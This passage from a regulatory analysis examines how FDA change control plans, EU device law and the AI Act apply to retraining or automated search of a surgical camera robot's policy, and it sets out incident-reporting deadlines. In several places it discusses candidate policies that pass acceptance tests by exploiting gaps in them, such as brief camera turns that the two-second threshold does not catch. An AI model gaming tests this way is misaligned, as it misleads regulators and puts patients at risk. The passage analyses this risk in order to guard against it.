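| Also follows the surgeon's eyes | New application, because it needs a new input |
| Replaces the network with hand-written rules and passes the test | Outside this entry, which covers only weights and settings, so probably a new application |
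| Learns to guess where the instruments will go next and moves the camera there early | Within the wording of the entry, but nobody assessed this behaviour |

The last candidate is the most troublesome. It uses only the permitted inputs, changes only the weights and may lose the instruments less often than any other, but if the surgeon pauses over a bleeding vessel, the camera may already be turning away. A brief turn would not fail the run, because the entry counts only absences of more than two seconds. In the FDA's patient monitor example, retraining also produced an unplanned ability to predict, and the maker needed a new application because it wanted to advertise that ability. The surgical robot's maker might not notice such an ability. Engineers should therefore compare how the old and new policies move, as they would for an inspection robot, and under the plan any new kind of movement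 should be a reason to stop.

A separate policy for each of 50 hospitals would be much more expensive. Four updates a year would mean 200 tests and 90,000 runs.

### Can a plan cover an open-ended search?

Change plans approved in advance arguably suit bounded retraining but not open-ended search. Before the device goes on sale, the FDA asks the maker for specific changes, a reason for each, and an assessment of how they interact. With a search, the maker learns what the change is only when the search has finished, and may never learn the reason for it. If the search can rewrite the code, the possible changes are endless, and the maker can't assess the risks of changes it hasn't thought of.

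The reply is that a plan can specify the test and leave the method open. The FDA already accepts ordinary retraining, even though nobody knows the new weights in advance. Its patient monitor entry specifies a lower false alarm rate and a margin for sensitivity, not the weights. The FDA also notes that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. If a candidate passes a demanding test that the search had no access to, it arguably doesn't matter whether an engineer, a training program or a coding agent produced it.

 

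This reply depends on the test measuring nearly everything that matters. Retraining on more data with the same aim usually gives a policy that behaves much like the old one, so a gap in the test may do little harm. A search, however, selects whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well because of the gap. Repeated attempts would also raise the risk of a false pass, so the specimen entry allows one candidate per test.

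The reply is fairly convincing for the camera assistant, because the surgeon sees a bad movement almost at once and can take over, and the separate controller limits speed and depth whatever the policy does. It is much weaker for a policy that cuts tissue, because tests on artificial tissue may not reveal a mistake and the harm may appear only weeks later. Even for the camera, the maker should restrict what the search can change, since the FDA asks makers to describe the method as well as the test.

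The search tool can change too. If a coding agent from another company runs the search, a new version of that agent may change the method described in the protocol. If the robot itself runs another company's AI model, an update to the model changes the robot directly. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices with generative AI, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA paper covers changes initiated by a model's developer. Developers might be able to give the FDA confidential information about their models, but the device maker would remain responsible for showing that its product is safe and effective. The simplest way for a maker to keep control is to freeze the model it uses.

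### The European Union

To sell a surgical robot in the EU, a maker needs a certificate from a notified body under the Medical Device Regulation. The maker must tell the notified body about substantial changes it plans to its quality system or the range of devices covered, and the notified body decides whether to examine them. The regulation has no equivalent of the FDA's authorised plan.

The AI Act comes closer, because Article 43 exempts changes that the maker of a learning system determined in advance. The maker must have described these changes in the technical documentation at the first assessment, along with how the system will continue to comply. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes other changes planned in the first assessment, so a policy that the maker retrains on its own computers and then freezes should be exempt too.

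For a surgical robot, a notified body takes part in that assessment, so the maker has less freedom than a machinery maker to rely on a vague plan. But the AI Act does not prescribe a protocol or acceptance limits in as much detail as the FDA does. It also has looser rules for unplanned changes, which count as substantial modifications only if they affect compliance with the Act or alter the intended purpose. So the camera policy made of hand-written rules might not be a substantial modification under the Act, although it falls outside the specimen FDA entry. The maker would still have to follow device law's rules on changes.

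These requirements will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* describes European Parliament amendments from March 2026 that would have moved the product laws into the part of the Act with few direct obligations. The final law did this only for machinery. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* reports that negotiators reached a separate compromise on overlaps for medical devices and several other products.

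Systems already on the market by the August 2028 date have a grace period with no fixed end, and the high-risk requirements apply to them only once their design changes significantly. According to the Act's recitals, a significant change means essentially the same as a substantial modification, so planned retraining should not end the grace period. This is difficult to apply to older robots because they never had a first assessment under the AI Act in which their makers could have planned any changes.

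If the camera assistant goes on sale in May 2028 and its maker retrains the policy that September, the maker could argue that it had planned the retraining in its assessment under device law. An authority could reply that only an assessment under the AI Act counts. A cautious maker might avoid the dispute by freezing the software, which would preserve the exemption but deprive patients of any improvement. A more sensible approach would be to document the planned changes before the first sale and ask the notified body to review them.

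In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices into the same part of the AI Act as machinery and let makers agree on change control plans with their notified bodies. A maker could then have a European plan much like its American one, though under device law instead of the AI Act.

### Reporting incidents

An authorised plan does not relieve a maker of its duty to report harm. The main deadlines are:

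| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US maker | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days |
| US maker | An event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| US hospital | A death, to the FDA and the maker; a serious injury, to the maker | 10 working days |
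| US maker | A correction or removal made to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days |
| EU maker | A serious incident | 15 days |
| EU maker | A death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health | 10 days |
| EU maker | A serious threat to public health | 2 days |

The reporting periods generally start when the maker or hospital learns of the event or, for a correction, when the maker begins it. Weekly updates could replace the installed version four times before a 30-day report is due, so the maker should save that version and its logs on the first day of the period.

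US and EU reporting rules both cover some near misses. When the camera assistant drives the lens towards an artery and the surgeon stops it in time, US law requires the maker to report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury. In the EU, a serious incident includes one that might have led to death or serious harm. But US hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that injure nobody, so the maker may never hear of them unless the robot records them.

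A US maker that reinstalls an earlier software version to reduce a risk to health is making a correction, which it must normally report to the FDA within 10 working days. As a condition of a plan, the FDA can also require the maker to notify it when the device does not work as intended under that plan.

The AI Act adds little for medical devices. Makers report injuries under device law and file incident reports under the AI Act only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of patients.

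*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes closer monitoring for AI devices whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and relying on the existing rules for the rest. A surgical policy found by automated search would probably meet both conditions if it controlled a cutting instrument. The camera assistant is a less clear case, because most of its failures are brief losses of view that injure nobody.

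Makers rarely have to report such failures individually, but the failures can still reveal a bad update. EU makers must report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. If surgeons had to take over the camera in 2% of operations before an update and 6% afterwards, the maker might have to report the trend even if no patient was hurt. The maker could detect the rise only if the robot counted the takeovers and recorded which policy was running.
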